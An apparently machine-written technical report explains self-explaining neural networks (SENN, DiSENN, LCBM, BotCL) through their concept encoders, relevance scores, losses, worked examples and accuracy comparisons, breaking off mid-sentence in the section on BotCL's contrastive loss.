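# Neural networks that learn their own concepts and relevance scores: how to build and test them

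## What these models are and how to read one of their predictions

A self-explaining neural network is a classifier that produces an explanation as part of making each prediction. A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, which a training procedure tunes until the outputs fit a set of examples. In most neural networks, nobody can follow how the input led to the answer. A self-explaining network bases its last step on a small set of concepts, which are features it learns in training and its builders do not specify beforehand. One part of the network computes how strongly each concept is present in the input (the concept's activation). Another part gives each concept a relevance score for each possible class. For each class, the model multiplies each concept's activation by its relevance score and adds up the products. It predicts the class with the highest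 total.

*Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) introduced the design and its name, usually shortened to SENN. The paper develops the design by generalizing linear regression in stages.

### From linear regression to learned concepts

Linear regression predicts a number by weighting each input feature and adding:

f(x) = θ₀ + θ₁x₁ + … + θₙxₙ

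A model of house prices might add 3,000 euros for each square metre of floor, subtract 500 for each year of the building's age, and add a constant. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give three reasons for calling such a model interpretable. Its inputs are measured quantities, so a reader knows what "floor area" refers to. Each parameter shows how much its feature raises or lowers the prediction. Because the model adds the terms, the effect of floor area stays separate from the effect of age.

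Linear regression is rigid because a square metre adds the same amount to the prediction for every house. The first step is therefore to let the coefficients depend on the input, which gives f(x) = θ(x)ᵀx, where a neural network produces θ(x). The notation means "multiply matching entries and add". This makes the model too flexible. For any function F, we can set θ₁(x) = F(x)/x₁ and every other coefficient to zero. The weighted sum then equals F exactly wherever x₁ is not zero, and the "explanation" assigns everything to the first feature. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accept that without a further constraint the model is no more interpretable than any deep network. They therefore make the coefficients change little between nearby inputs, so that around any one input the model behaves almost like an ordinary linear regression.

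The second step replaces raw inputs with concepts, because a single pixel means very little to a person. A doctor looking at a scan, for example, thinks about whether tissue is irregular or elongated. A concept encoder h turns the input x into k numbers, and the model becomes f(x) = θ(x)ᵀh(x). Experts can design h by hand, h can measure distances to stored examples, or a network can learn h from data. This report is mostly about the last case.

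When the inputs are already meaningful, h can pass them on unchanged. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola did this with COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants published by the news organisation ProPublica. It contains demographic features, the number of prior offences and a private company's scores for the risk of reoffending. Their model got 82.0% of test cases right, against 78.5% for logistic regression, the standard linear classifier. The model learned no concepts, so the gain came from its input-dependent coefficients.

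The third step replaces the sum with a more general function g, called the aggregator. This matters more for the definition than in practice, since every network in the 2018 experiments used a plain sum.

With several classes, each concept needs one relevance score per class, so θ(x) becomes a matrix with a row for each class and a column for each concept. *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (2025), an application of the design, writes the model as a relevance matrix times a concept vector.

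### The definition and its five conditions

Put together, the three steps give the general form of a self-explaining model:

f(x) = g(θ₁(x)h₁(x), …, θₖ(x)hₖ(x))

Each product θᵢ(x)hᵢ(x) is the contribution of concept i. The explanation of a prediction lists the activation and relevance of each of the k concepts. The form alone guarantees little, as the F(x)/x₁ trick shows, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola add five conditions.

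Two of them concern the aggregator. It must be additively separable, meaning that it is a sum of parts that each depend on only one contribution, so no concept can alter the effect of another at this stage. It must also be monotone, meaning that it never falls when a contribution rises. A plain sum meets both requirements, and so does a weighted sum with positive weights.

The condition on the relevance scores is the one that does the most work. Around every input x₀ there must be some neighbourhood, and some constant L, for which

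‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

The bars measure distance. The relevance scores can change by at most L times as much as the concepts do, so two nearby images with identical activations must get identical relevance scores. This rules out the crudest workaround, in which the encoder outputs a constant and the relevance network does all the classifying. If h is constant, the right-hand side is zero, so θ cannot vary nearby either. But L can differ from place to place and has no upper limit, and the condition gives less protection where L is larger.

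In practice, training only approximates this condition, through a stability penalty that uses two kinds of derivative. The gradient of a score lists how fast the score changes as each input number changes. The Jacobian extends this to a function with several outputs, such as the concept encoder. For the encoder, it is a table of rates with one row per concept and one column per input number.

The last two conditions require that each hᵢ(x) be an interpretable representation of the input and that k be small. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give no formula for either and leave both to whoever builds the model for a particular problem. A network can therefore satisfy every part of the definition that a computer could check while its concepts mean nothing to anyone.

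### What the explanations and the concepts should achieve

Since interpretability is hard to measure directly, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola break it into three aims for explanations: explicitness (a person can understand them at once), faithfulness (the relevance scores reflect what matters to the prediction) and stability (similar inputs get similar explanations). A model's explanations could be clear and consistent across similar images but still be wrong about what matters to its predictions.

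The SENN paper's three goals for concepts are fidelity, diversity and grounding. Fidelity means that the concepts preserve the relevant information in the input. SENN pursues it with an autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses the input into a few numbers and a decoder network tries to rebuild the input from them. If the rebuilt input is close to the original, the numbers have kept most of its information. Diversity means that a few non-overlapping concepts should be enough to describe an input. SENN encourages this through sparsity, which means training the network to keep most activations at or near zero for any one input. Grounding means that people can recognise what a concept stands for. SENN has no training term for this. Instead, the paper shows the images on which each concept is most active, and readers have to work out what those images have in common.

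Later work keeps roughly this list. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025) ask that concepts capture the key features of the data, carry enough information for the task, and correspond to human ideas. They regard the last of these as automatic when people supply the concepts and as a major challenge when nobody does. Their model, LCBM, gives each concept a vector (a list of numbers) alongside its activation, to hold detail that one number cannot. Researchers in this field often compare two vectors by cosine similarity, which depends only on their directions. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

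### One prediction, worked through

These models are usually tested first on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. In a hypothetical example, a SENN with three concepts receives a handwritten 7. Example images suggest that concept 1 is a diagonal stroke, concept 2 is a curled base and concept 3 is a line across the top. To keep the sums short, the example uses only the classes "7" and "2".

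| | Activation | Relevance for "7" | Contribution to "7" | Relevance for "2" | Contribution to "2" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept 1 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.80 | −0.5 | −0.45 |
| Concept 2 | 0.1 | −1.0 | −0.10 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Concept 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Score | | | 2.00 | | 0.10 |

To turn scores into probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total of the results. For "7" that gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.11), or about 0.87.

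The diagonal stroke supplies 1.8 of the 2.0 points for "7" and also lowers the score for "2". The curled base has the largest relevance score in the table, 2.5, but it is barely present in this image, so it adds only 0.25 to "2". The line across the top adds 0.30 to both classes, so deleting it leaves the probability at 0.87. Deleting the diagonal stroke changes the scores to 0.20 for "7" and 0.55 for "2", and the model predicts "2".

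The relevance scores in this example are easier to read because all the activations are positive, but a SENN can also have negative activations. If concept 1 had an activation of −0.9, the same relevance of +2.0 would take 1.8 points away from "7". A positive relevance score therefore means only that the concept raises the class score when its activation is positive. Reversing the sign of concept 1's activations and relevance scores throughout the model would leave every prediction unchanged, but a bar chart of relevance would then show the diagonal stroke as evidence against "7". The contribution would stay the same, so it is the safer number to look at. LCBM avoids this problem because its activations are either 0 or 1, and De Santis and colleagues display the product of weight and activation as the concept's importance.

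The 1.8 points apply only to this image with these relevance scores. If someone erased the diagonal stroke, the relevance network would compute new scores for the altered image, and the total for "7" might not fall by 1.8. It would fall by about that much only if the relevance scores stayed about the same, which is why the condition on θ is so important to SENN's design.

Real explanations take the same form. In one MNIST example, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola restricted the model to a few concepts and compared its explanations for two digits. One concept, whose top examples were mostly the diagonal strokes of 7s, counted strongly towards the prediction for both digits. Another, whose top examples were largely stylised 2s, mattered for the second digit but counted against the prediction for the first. The network produced only numbers, and the researchers interpreted the concepts as "diagonal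 stroke" and "stylised 2" from a grid of images.

### Models with labelled concepts

A close relative, the concept bottleneck model, also predicts from concepts but learns them from human annotations. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained theirs on examples with both task labels, which give the right answer, and concept labels, which record the features present. One of their datasets was CUB-200, a standard collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. They used 112 yes-or-no attributes from it, such as wing colour and beak shape. Training pushes each number in the bottleneck to match one named attribute. A birdwatcher who sees that the model has the wing colour wrong can correct that number and get a new prediction. Changing a number in a SENN is just as easy, but someone must first work out what it stands for and what its value should be.

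In a concept bottleneck model, the prediction depends on the input only through the concepts. In a SENN, the relevance network also takes in the whole input, so information can also affect the prediction through the weights this network assigns to the concepts.

Might a SENN find the experts' concepts without help? Koh and colleagues checked this on 36,369 knee x-rays, for which radiologists had graded ten clinical features such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. Their bottleneck models predicted these grades with an average error of about 0.53. When they instead trained a simple linear readout on the inside of an ordinary network, the error was 0.68, and on the inside of a SENN it was again 0.68. So the pressure towards interpretable concepts had brought the SENN no closer to the radiologists' vocabulary than ordinary training does. This is one dataset and one kind of readout, and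 the SENN may have found other features that a person could make sense of. (Koh and colleagues could not run the comparison on the birds because the standard SENN code needed too much memory.)

Surveys of the field make the same distinction. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *What's in the Bottle?*, separate SENN from concept bottleneck models because its concepts need not match any human meaning. Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, class SENN's concepts as an "unsupervised concept basis", meaning clusters of similar samples that the network forms on its own. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, say that learning without concept labels scales with no annotation effort, but that the model deserves less trust because nobody controls what it learns.

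"Unsupervised" is slightly misleading because it refers only to the concepts. A SENN still learns from task labels, which Sinha and Zhang describe as weak supervision for the concepts, and LCBM's training objective also includes a term for predicting the class. The concepts will therefore tend to capture whatever separates the given classes, and sorting the same photographs by habitat instead of species could well produce different concepts.

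Labels can also come in through a pretrained network. Many image models start from one already trained to classify ImageNet, a database of more than 14 million hand-annotated photographs, usually in a version with a thousand categories. *AnyBottle* (2026), a method that needs no concept annotations, builds on a frozen pretrained network and uses a second, black-box model to guide its choice of concepts.

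### Explanations fitted to a finished model

The other common approach explains a trained model without changing it. LIME, a widely used post-hoc method, runs a trained classifier on many altered copies of an input and fits a small linear model to its outputs. Other post-hoc methods look for concepts inside the trained network, and their output can look just like a SENN's, with an activation, a weight and a contribution for each concept.

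The difference is in which model the contributions explain. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) analyses methods that place an autoencoder inside a trained network. An encoder extracts concepts from the network's internal representation, and a decoder rebuilds that representation from the concepts. The contributions then explain the prediction the network would make from the rebuilt representation, which may differ from the one it actually made. Kůr and colleagues prove that if the rest of the network can magnify a change by at most a factor L, the typical difference between the two predictions is at most L times the typical reconstruction error. A SENN has no such gap, because its contributions sum to the prediction itself.

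Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis*, say a main reason to want built-in explanations in medicine is that post-hoc ones may not be faithful to the model. But Poeta and colleagues point out that post-hoc methods are the only option when a model already exists and nobody can retrain it, and that they don't reduce its accuracy. The built-in sum does have an advantage, but it explains only the last step. In the worked example, it shows that the diagonal stroke contributed exactly 1.8 points to "7", but how the encoder arrived at 0.9 and the relevance network at 2.0 is as hard to follow as the inside of any other neural network.

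## Learning concepts by reconstructing the input

The SENN in the worked example already had a concept for diagonal strokes, but training on task labels alone does little to make an encoder learn one. With ten concepts and ten digits, the encoder could make one concept a score for "this is a 7", and the relevance network could give that concept a constant relevance of 1 for the class "7" and 0 for every other class. If the other nine concepts worked the same way, the network could classify well and would perfectly meet the condition on relevance scores, because the scores would never change. But its explanation for every 7 would only restate the prediction that the image looks like a 7.

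Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore also require that a decoder be able to reconstruct the image from the concepts. The class alone is only enough to draw an average 7, so to reproduce a particular 7, the concepts must also encode how far it leans, how thick the line is and whether a bar crosses the stem.

### SENN's loss and architecture

Training a network means adjusting its values to make a number called the loss as small as possible. If h_dec is the decoder and x̂ = h_dec(h(x)) is the rebuilt input, SENN's loss is

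L_y(f(x), y) + λ L_θ(f) + ξ L_h(x, x̂)

The classification loss L_y is large when the model gives the correct label y a low probability. L_θ is the stability penalty:

L_θ(f) = ‖∇ₓf(x) − θ(x)ᵀJₓʰ(x)‖

Here ∇ₓf(x) is the gradient of the class score, and θ(x)ᵀJₓʰ(x) is what that gradient would be if the relevance scores were constant. The penalty is zero when the two agree. The concept loss L_h grows with the difference between the input and its reconstruction. The constants λ and ξ weight the last two terms.

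This formula has no separate term for sparsity, although Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola rely on sparsity to keep the concepts diverse and call ξ the sparsity strength in their appendix. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, by Hussain, Hoenes and colleagues, describes how four graduate students rebuilt SENN from scratch. The students' concept loss adds a sparsity loss to the reconstruction loss, which is probably what Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola intended.

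The encoder, decoder and relevance network train together, so the concepts are a compromise between what helps reconstruct the input and what helps classify it.

For MNIST, the encoder has two convolutional layers, with 10 and 20 channels, followed by a fully connected layer with one output per concept. A convolutional layer slides small pattern detectors over the image, and each channel records where one detector responds. A fully connected layer computes each output from all of its inputs. The relevance network has the same layout but ends in ten outputs per concept, one for each digit. With 20 concepts, as in Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's poster, the encoder compresses 784 pixel values into 20 activations and the relevance network produces 200 scores.

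They trained with Adam, a standard optimisation method, at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and with ξ = 2 × 10⁻⁵. Test error on MNIST stayed below 1.3% for any reasonable settings. It is hard to tell from ξ alone how strongly reconstruction shaped the concepts, because an implementation that sums the error over all 784 pixels gives the reconstruction term 784 times the weight of one that averages it.

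Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also trained a SENN on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, and reached 78.56% accuracy. They kept the small encoder but gave the relevance network five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, because they rely mainly on the relevance scores for the model's power. The encoder, which is responsible for learning meaningful concepts, is therefore much simpler than the relevance network.

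### Why sparse concepts can still overlap

Sparsity limits how many concepts are active for one image, but not what each concept contains. As Hussain and colleagues point out, a single concept for digits may mix thickness with roundness. Suppose half of all digits are thick, half are round, and the two are independent. A network could learn four concepts: thick and round, thick and angular, thin and round, and thin and angular. Only one is active for each image, but each mixes the two properties. Separate concepts for "thick" and "round" would also average one active concept per image. Both sets allow the same reconstruction, so neither the sparsity penalty nor the decoder favors the separate concepts.

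A common sparsity penalty adds up the absolute values of the activations, and a network can reduce this sum without activating fewer concepts. If it halves every activation and doubles every relevance score, the sparsity penalty falls by half but all contributions stay the same. The stability penalty doesn't change either, and the decoder can compensate by doubling its first set of weights.

### DiSENN: a price on information

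Hussain and colleagues matched SENN's accuracy on MNIST but had trouble finding predictions whose explanations made sense. They blamed this partly on mixed concepts, so they proposed DiSENN (disentangled SENN). In a disentangled representation, each learned number responds to one underlying factor in the data, such as the width of a digit, and hardly at all to the others.

DiSENN replaces the autoencoder with a β-VAE. An ordinary autoencoder gives each concept a single activation. A variational autoencoder (VAE) gives it a mean μᵢ and a spread σᵢ, and then draws the value at random:

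zᵢ = μᵢ + σᵢε

where ε is noise from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The decoder has to rebuild the image from these noisy values. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, give the quantity that training maximises:

E[log p(x|z)] − β KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term is high when the decoder, given the noisy values, assigns a high probability to the original image. In the second term, q(z|x) is the distribution that the encoder produces for this image, and p(z), the prior, is a set of independent standard normal distributions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and it is zero when they are identical. In SENN's notation, DiSENN's concept loss is this expression with its sign reversed:

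L_h = −E[log p(x|z)] + β KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The relevance network and the final sum stay as they were.

For a single concept, the KL term is ½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1). If a concept has μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image, its KL term is zero, but its value is pure noise and gives the decoder no information about the image. A concept with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 gives the decoder a precise value, and its KL term is about 3.8 nats (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits). The KL term thus penalizes concepts for carrying information, and β sets the strength of the penalty, with β = 1 giving an ordinary VAE.

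Burgess and colleagues showed the effect on images of a single blurred dot, which differed only in the dot's horizontal and vertical position. An ordinary VAE spread the two coordinates over four latent dimensions (the learned numbers that serve as DiSENN's concepts), while the network with β = 150 used only two.

Burgess and colleagues suggest that a heavier penalty separates the factors because some factors help reconstruction more than others, so the network does best to record them more precisely. Each dimension has its own σ, so the network can give two factors different precision only by putting them in different dimensions. If this is right, the pressure to separate two factors should be weak where they are about equally useful to the decoder.

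A high β also has a cost. *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018) splits the KL term, averaged over the data, into two parts:

average KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) = I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

I(x; z) is the mutual information between the image and the concepts, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The second term measures how far the distribution of concepts over the whole dataset is from the independent prior. Only this term needs to shrink for the concepts to become independent. But β multiplies both terms, so raising it also removes information about the image from the concepts and makes the reconstructions worse.

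DiSENN uses its decoder to show what a concept means. It encodes an image, takes the mean μᵢ of one concept, and moves that value in equal steps from μᵢ − q to μᵢ + q, where q is a quantile of the concept's distribution, while keeping all other concepts fixed. The decoder draws an image at each step, producing a row that shows what the concept changes. In one example, a digit gets wider across the first row and changes angle across the second. A row like this covers much more of a concept's range than the few images that activate it most, and the decoder can draw digits that are not in the dataset.

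For a handwritten 7, Hussain and colleagues describe a row in which a round blob opens at its left corner to form a 7 and then turns into a diagonal stroke. This concept counted towards "7" and against "5", as it should. But the rows for the first two concepts in that explanation still overlapped, and they concluded that the concepts were not disentangled enough. They say the problem is reduced, but they show only a handful of pictures and do not measure disentanglement.

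A separate student project, *Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited*, had a similar result with a more elaborate design called VaeSENN. One β-VAE first learns "styles", such as the slant of a digit. Its decoder receives the class label, so the styles don't need to include it. Another β-VAE then learns the concepts, and its decoder receives the styles, so the concepts don't need to include those. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, VaeSENN was about as accurate as SENN. When random noise was added to the concepts, VaeSENN's decoder still drew recognisable digits more often than SENN's did. But VaeSENN's concepts were not clearly more distinct. The project recommends trying FactorVAE (from *Disentangling by Factorising*), which puts its extra penalty on dependence between the dimensions.

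### LCBM: on/off concepts with a vector attached

In SENN and DiSENN, a concept is a single number, and everything the decoder and the sum learn about the image has to pass through k such numbers. With few concepts, that is very little information. De Santis and colleagues designed LCBM (the Learnable Concept-Based Model) to keep the number of concepts small without losing so much. It processes an image as follows:

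1. A frozen pretrained network, called the backbone, turns the image into a list of numbers.
2. For each concept j, a small network turns this list into a vector cⱼ of 128 numbers.
3. The model compares cⱼ with a learned prototype tⱼ, which is a reference vector for that concept. It multiplies matching entries, adds up the products and squeezes the total into a probability πⱼ between 0 and 1.
4. It switches the concept on (1) with probability πⱼ and off (0) otherwise. Training needs derivatives, which a coin toss doesn't have, so it uses a smooth approximation of the toss.
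5. For each class i, a small network φᵢ computes a weight from the concept's own vector, wᵢⱼ = φᵢ(cⱼ). The class score is the sum of the weights of all the concepts that are on.

De Santis and colleagues give the example of a vehicle concept. Its on/off value would show only whether a vehicle is present, but its vector might record the vehicle's colour and size. A large red vehicle could then get a high weight for "fire engine", and a small white one a low weight.

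Unlike SENN, LCBM computes each concept's weight only from that concept's vector. This restriction is weaker than it looks, because each vector comes from the backbone's description of the whole image. The "vehicle" vector could also carry information about the road or the sky, and the weight could depend on that information.

LCBM's training objective treats the concepts as hidden causes of both the image and its label. Ideally, training would maximise the probability of the images and labels together, but this would mean summing over every possible setting of the concepts. Variational methods maximise a lower bound on the logarithm of that probability instead. For LCBM, the bound is

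E[log p(x|c)] + E[log p(y|c)] − KL(q(c|x) ‖ p(c))

The first term rewards concepts from which the decoder can rebuild the image, and the second rewards concepts that predict the label. The third, the KL term, keeps the concepts close to a prior under which each one is on with probability α. De Santis and colleagues link the three terms, in order, to their three aims for concepts. The link between the KL term and the last aim, matching human ideas, is loose because nothing in the formula refers to people. The term does encourage concepts that are on for a minority of images, which may suit the way people use concepts.

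The decoder receives each vector multiplied by its on/off value, so a concept that is off tells it nothing.

With α = 0.2, applying the prior to every image separately would cause a problem. For one concept, the KL divergence is

π ln(π/α) + (1 − π) ln((1 − π)/(1 − α))

and it is smallest at π = 0.2. The penalty would therefore push the network towards being 20% sure of every concept in every image. What one wants is a probability near 1 when the concept is present and near 0 when it is absent.

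De Santis and colleagues solve this by averaging π over a batch, the group of images processed in one training step, and comparing only the average with α. Suppose a concept is present in two images out of ten, and the network gets all ten right with full certainty. If the penalty applied to each image separately, it would be 1.61 for each of the two and 0.22 for each of the other eight, or 0.50 on average. For the batch, the average π is 0.2 and the penalty is zero. The penalty would also be zero if π were 0.2 for all ten images, so the batch version allows certainty but doesn't require it. The decoder and the classifier have to provide the pressure towards certainty, because they do worse when concepts switch on and off at random.

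### How LCBM compares with SENN and a black box

De Santis and colleagues tested LCBM on seven image datasets, training it three times on each from different random starting points (seeds). The task in MNIST Even/Odd is to tell whether a digit is even, and in MNIST Addition it is to add two digits. CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet contain small photographs in 100 and 200 classes, and Skin Lesions has 10,015 medical images in four broad groups. The other two datasets are CIFAR-10 and CUB-200, which contains images of birds.

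The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, as the backbone. It includes SENN, two other interpretable models, and a black box, which is an ordinary network without concepts. *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces BotCL, which learns on/off concepts without attached vectors. The table shows its stronger version, which compares images instead of rebuilding them. The other model, ProtoPNet, compares parts of an image with stored examples.

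| Dataset | Concepts in LCBM | SENN | BotCL | ProtoPNet | LCBM | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST Even/Odd | 10 | 96.1 | 98.0 | 97.5 | 97.3 | 98.6 |
| MNIST Addition | 10 | 59.6 | 44.8 | 70.5 | 75.4 | 73.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 15 | 75.6 | 77.1 | 75.3 | 81.3 | 81.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 43.5 | 33.7 | 50.8 | 57.9 | 59.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 30 | 38.2 | 33.6 | 39.6 | 57.8 | 57.6 |
| Skin Lesions | 14 | 76.8 | 81.7 | 81.8 | 81.8 | 82.2 |
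| CUB-200 | 112 | 44.8 | 51.1 | 55.8 | 60.5 | 68.0 |

LCBM's lead is largest when a few concepts must separate many classes. On Tiny ImageNet, with 30 concepts for 200 classes, it beats SENN by almost 20 points and matches the black box. On the bird dataset it falls 7.4 points short of the black box, although De Santis and colleagues say it never loses more than 1–2%.

LCBM's lead over SENN also depends on the backbone. De Santis and colleagues repeated the experiment with a vision transformer, a larger and more capable image network. SENN's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet rose to 66.3%, against 71.9% for LCBM, and the gap on CIFAR-100 shrank from 14.5 points to 4.4. The loss on the birds almost disappeared (78.1% against 78.7% for the black box), but on MNIST Addition LCBM went from 1.9 points ahead of the black box to 2.8 points behind. So a strong backbone makes up for much of the accuracy SENN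 loses by having only one number per concept.

SENN's results also depend on how it is built. Its 75.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is below the 78.56% that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola got from their own network, so the comparison may understate how accurate SENN can be.

LCBM also rebuilds images more accurately. The next table gives the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt values. The BotCL results are for the version with a decoder.

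| Dataset | BotCL | SENN | LCBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST Even/Odd | 1.40 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| MNIST Addition | 1.57 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1.35 | 1.10 | 0.72 |
| Skin Lesions | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| CUB-200 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

LCBM's lower error is unsurprising because its decoder has more numbers to work from. With 15 concepts on CIFAR-10, SENN's decoder would have 15 numbers. LCBM's decoder gets 128 for every concept that is on, or 384 if three are on. De Santis and colleagues give the same reason for the improvement. The lower error shows that the vectors hold a lot of information about the image, but it doesn't show that the on/off values, which users see, describe the image any better.

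The same caution applies to De Santis and colleagues' measurements of mutual information, which tracked how much information the concepts carried about the input and the label during training. In LCBM, both kinds of information rose throughout. In most of the other models, information about the label rose while information about the input fell, even in SENN and the version of BotCL with a decoder, which both have a training term for preserving the input.

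A SENN trains one small encoder both to reconstruct the input and to separate the classes. The reconstruction term does not guarantee that the concepts keep describing the input, because the classification loss can gradually outweigh it. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) explains that, in methods that treat concepts as directions inside a network, reconstruction selects the directions that best rebuild the data, while supervised training selects those that best separate the classes.

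### When reconstruction helps

A decoder is most useful when the features that matter for the task fill much of the image and appear in predictable places. Handwritten digits meet both conditions. Wang and colleagues note that a 7 in MNIST almost always has its sharp angle at the top right, so the decoder can infer what to draw and where even from an on/off concept. In their tests, BotCL with a decoder did slightly better on MNIST than the version that compares images (98.3% against 98.0%) but worse on the birds (69.3% against 74.0%). A bird can be anywhere in a photograph, so the decoder can't infer from a "yellow head" concept where to draw the head.

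LCBM shows that a model with a decoder can still classify natural photographs well if it represents each concept with a vector instead of a single number. It is less clear whether the decoder contributes to that accuracy. De Santis and colleagues varied the size of the vectors but left the decoder in place. Accuracy rose with vector size before levelling off, so they chose a size of 128.

Comparing images pixel by pixel also favours whatever covers the most pixels. Suppose a bird's beak takes up 1% of a photograph whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. A decoder error of 0.5 in every beak pixel adds 0.0025 to the mean squared error, while an error of only 0.06 in every other pixel adds about 0.0036. A concept for the exact shade of the sky therefore lowers the error more than one for the beak, even if the beak identifies the species.

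Burgess and colleagues observed this kind of ordering directly. They used dSprites, a set of simple white shapes on a black background, and gave a simplified model the true factors behind each image but limited how much information it could pass on. With less than 5 nats, the model recorded only position. Scale came next, from about 6 nats, followed by shape and finally rotation. Position came first because drawing a shape a few pixels out of place misplaces almost every edge. Position would not help a model name the shape, however, even though it is the most valuable factor for reconstruction.

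SENN's results on CIFAR-10 fit this pattern. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe its concepts as dominated by conspicuous colours and patterns such as stripes. Judging by its explanation, the model classified a deer as a ship apparently because of the blue background. The classification loss may also have encouraged such concepts, since ships tend to have blue backgrounds.

A weak decoder makes matters worse, because when it reconstructs images badly, the error no longer shows whether the concepts lack information or the decoder cannot use it. Training also pushes the encoder towards features that are easy to reconstruct. De Santis and colleagues list the decoder as LCBM's first limitation, since its five convolutional layers struggle to turn the concepts back into images. LCBM therefore cannot show concepts the way DiSENN does, which requires clear decoded images, and its users have to rely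 on top-activating examples.

An alternative to reconstructing pixels is to reconstruct the features that a pretrained network computes from the image. Stange, Lo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Role of the Bottleneck in Slot-Based Models Through Covariance Regularization*, compared the two approaches in models that divide a scene into a few vectors, ideally one per object. They tried to make pixel reconstruction competitive on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and improved it, but it still performed worse than DINOSAUR, which reconstructs features. These models are not self-explaining classifiers, but reconstructing pixels poses the same difficulty for both. The drawback of reconstructing features is that they are not pictures, so the decoder cannot show what a concept looks like.

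### How many concepts to use

Using too few concepts hurts both accuracy and reconstruction, while using too many makes the explanation unreadable and keeps some models from training properly. Wang and colleagues found both effects in BotCL and advise tuning the number of concepts, k, separately for each dataset.

LCBM got good results with few concepts, but on the five datasets that have human annotations, De Santis and colleagues set k to the number of annotated concepts: 10 digits for the two MNIST tasks, 20 broad categories for CIFAR-100, 14 types of skin lesion and 112 bird attributes. The model never received those annotations, but someone with a new, unannotated dataset would have to choose k another way.

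For a β-VAE, and so for DiSENN, it makes sense to start with more concepts than one expects to need. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) reports that in a β-VAE trained on dSprites, the KL divergence of some dimensions fell almost to zero, so they carried hardly any information. The paper recommends making the number of dimensions substantially larger than the expected number of factors. The builder can then leave out of the explanation any concept whose KL divergence stays near zero.

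A practical way to choose k for SENN and LCBM is to train with several values of k and several seeds, plot accuracy and reconstruction error, and take the smallest k beyond which neither improves much. If the two measures level off at different points, accuracy is the better guide, because the extra concepts that improve only reconstruction may describe just the background.

*AnyBottle* lets k vary. It orders its concepts, adding at each step the one that best accounts for the model's current mistakes. During training it repeatedly cuts this list short at random points, so the model learns to predict from the first three concepts, the first ten or any other number. The model may then need only a few concepts for an easy image and use more for a hard one.

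## Learning concepts by comparing images and locating parts

A decoder pushes the concepts to describe everything in an image, including the parts that don't matter for the task. Training can also shape concepts without labels by comparing images, so that photographs that belong together get similar activations. It can also tie each concept to a place in the input, which lets a user see where the model found it. BotCL does both. Wang and colleagues took the idea of an extra training signal for concepts from SENN, but they doubted that a decoder could provide one for natural photographs.

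### From an attention map to a prediction

BotCL processes an image in four steps:

1. A backbone network turns the image into a grid F of feature vectors, one for each patch. The model adds a position code to each vector, which gives F′.
2. Each concept κ has a prototype c_κ, a vector that the model learns in training and then uses for every image. The model compares the prototype with each patch to get an attention map, a_κ = φ(Q(c_κ)ᵀK(F′)). Q and K are small networks that make the prototype and the features comparable, and φ scales the results to between 0 and 1. A high value means that the concept appears at that patch.
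3. The activation of the concept is t_κ = tanh(Σₘ a_κₘ), where the sum runs over all patches and tanh squeezes it to below 1.
4. The class scores are ŷ = Wt, where W is a table of weights with one row per class and one column per concept.

If the attention is 0.9 at three patches and zero elsewhere, the sum is 2.7 and the activation is 0.99. A single weak match of 0.3 gives an activation of 0.29. The sum discards the location, so a yellow head counts the same wherever it is in the photograph.

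BotCL has no relevance network, so the weights in W are the same for every image, and the image can affect the class scores only through the k activations. The attention maps also help the user see which area of the image produced each activation, but they are not exact. The backbone mixes information from neighbouring patches before producing F, so something outside the highlighted area may also have affected the activation.

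### Comparing pairs of images

The contrastive loss, BotCL's alternative to a decoder, compares the activations of two images. It first rescales them from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 1:

t̂ = 2t − 1

Two images now agree on a concept if both have it or both lack it. For a pair with classes y and y′, the model computes

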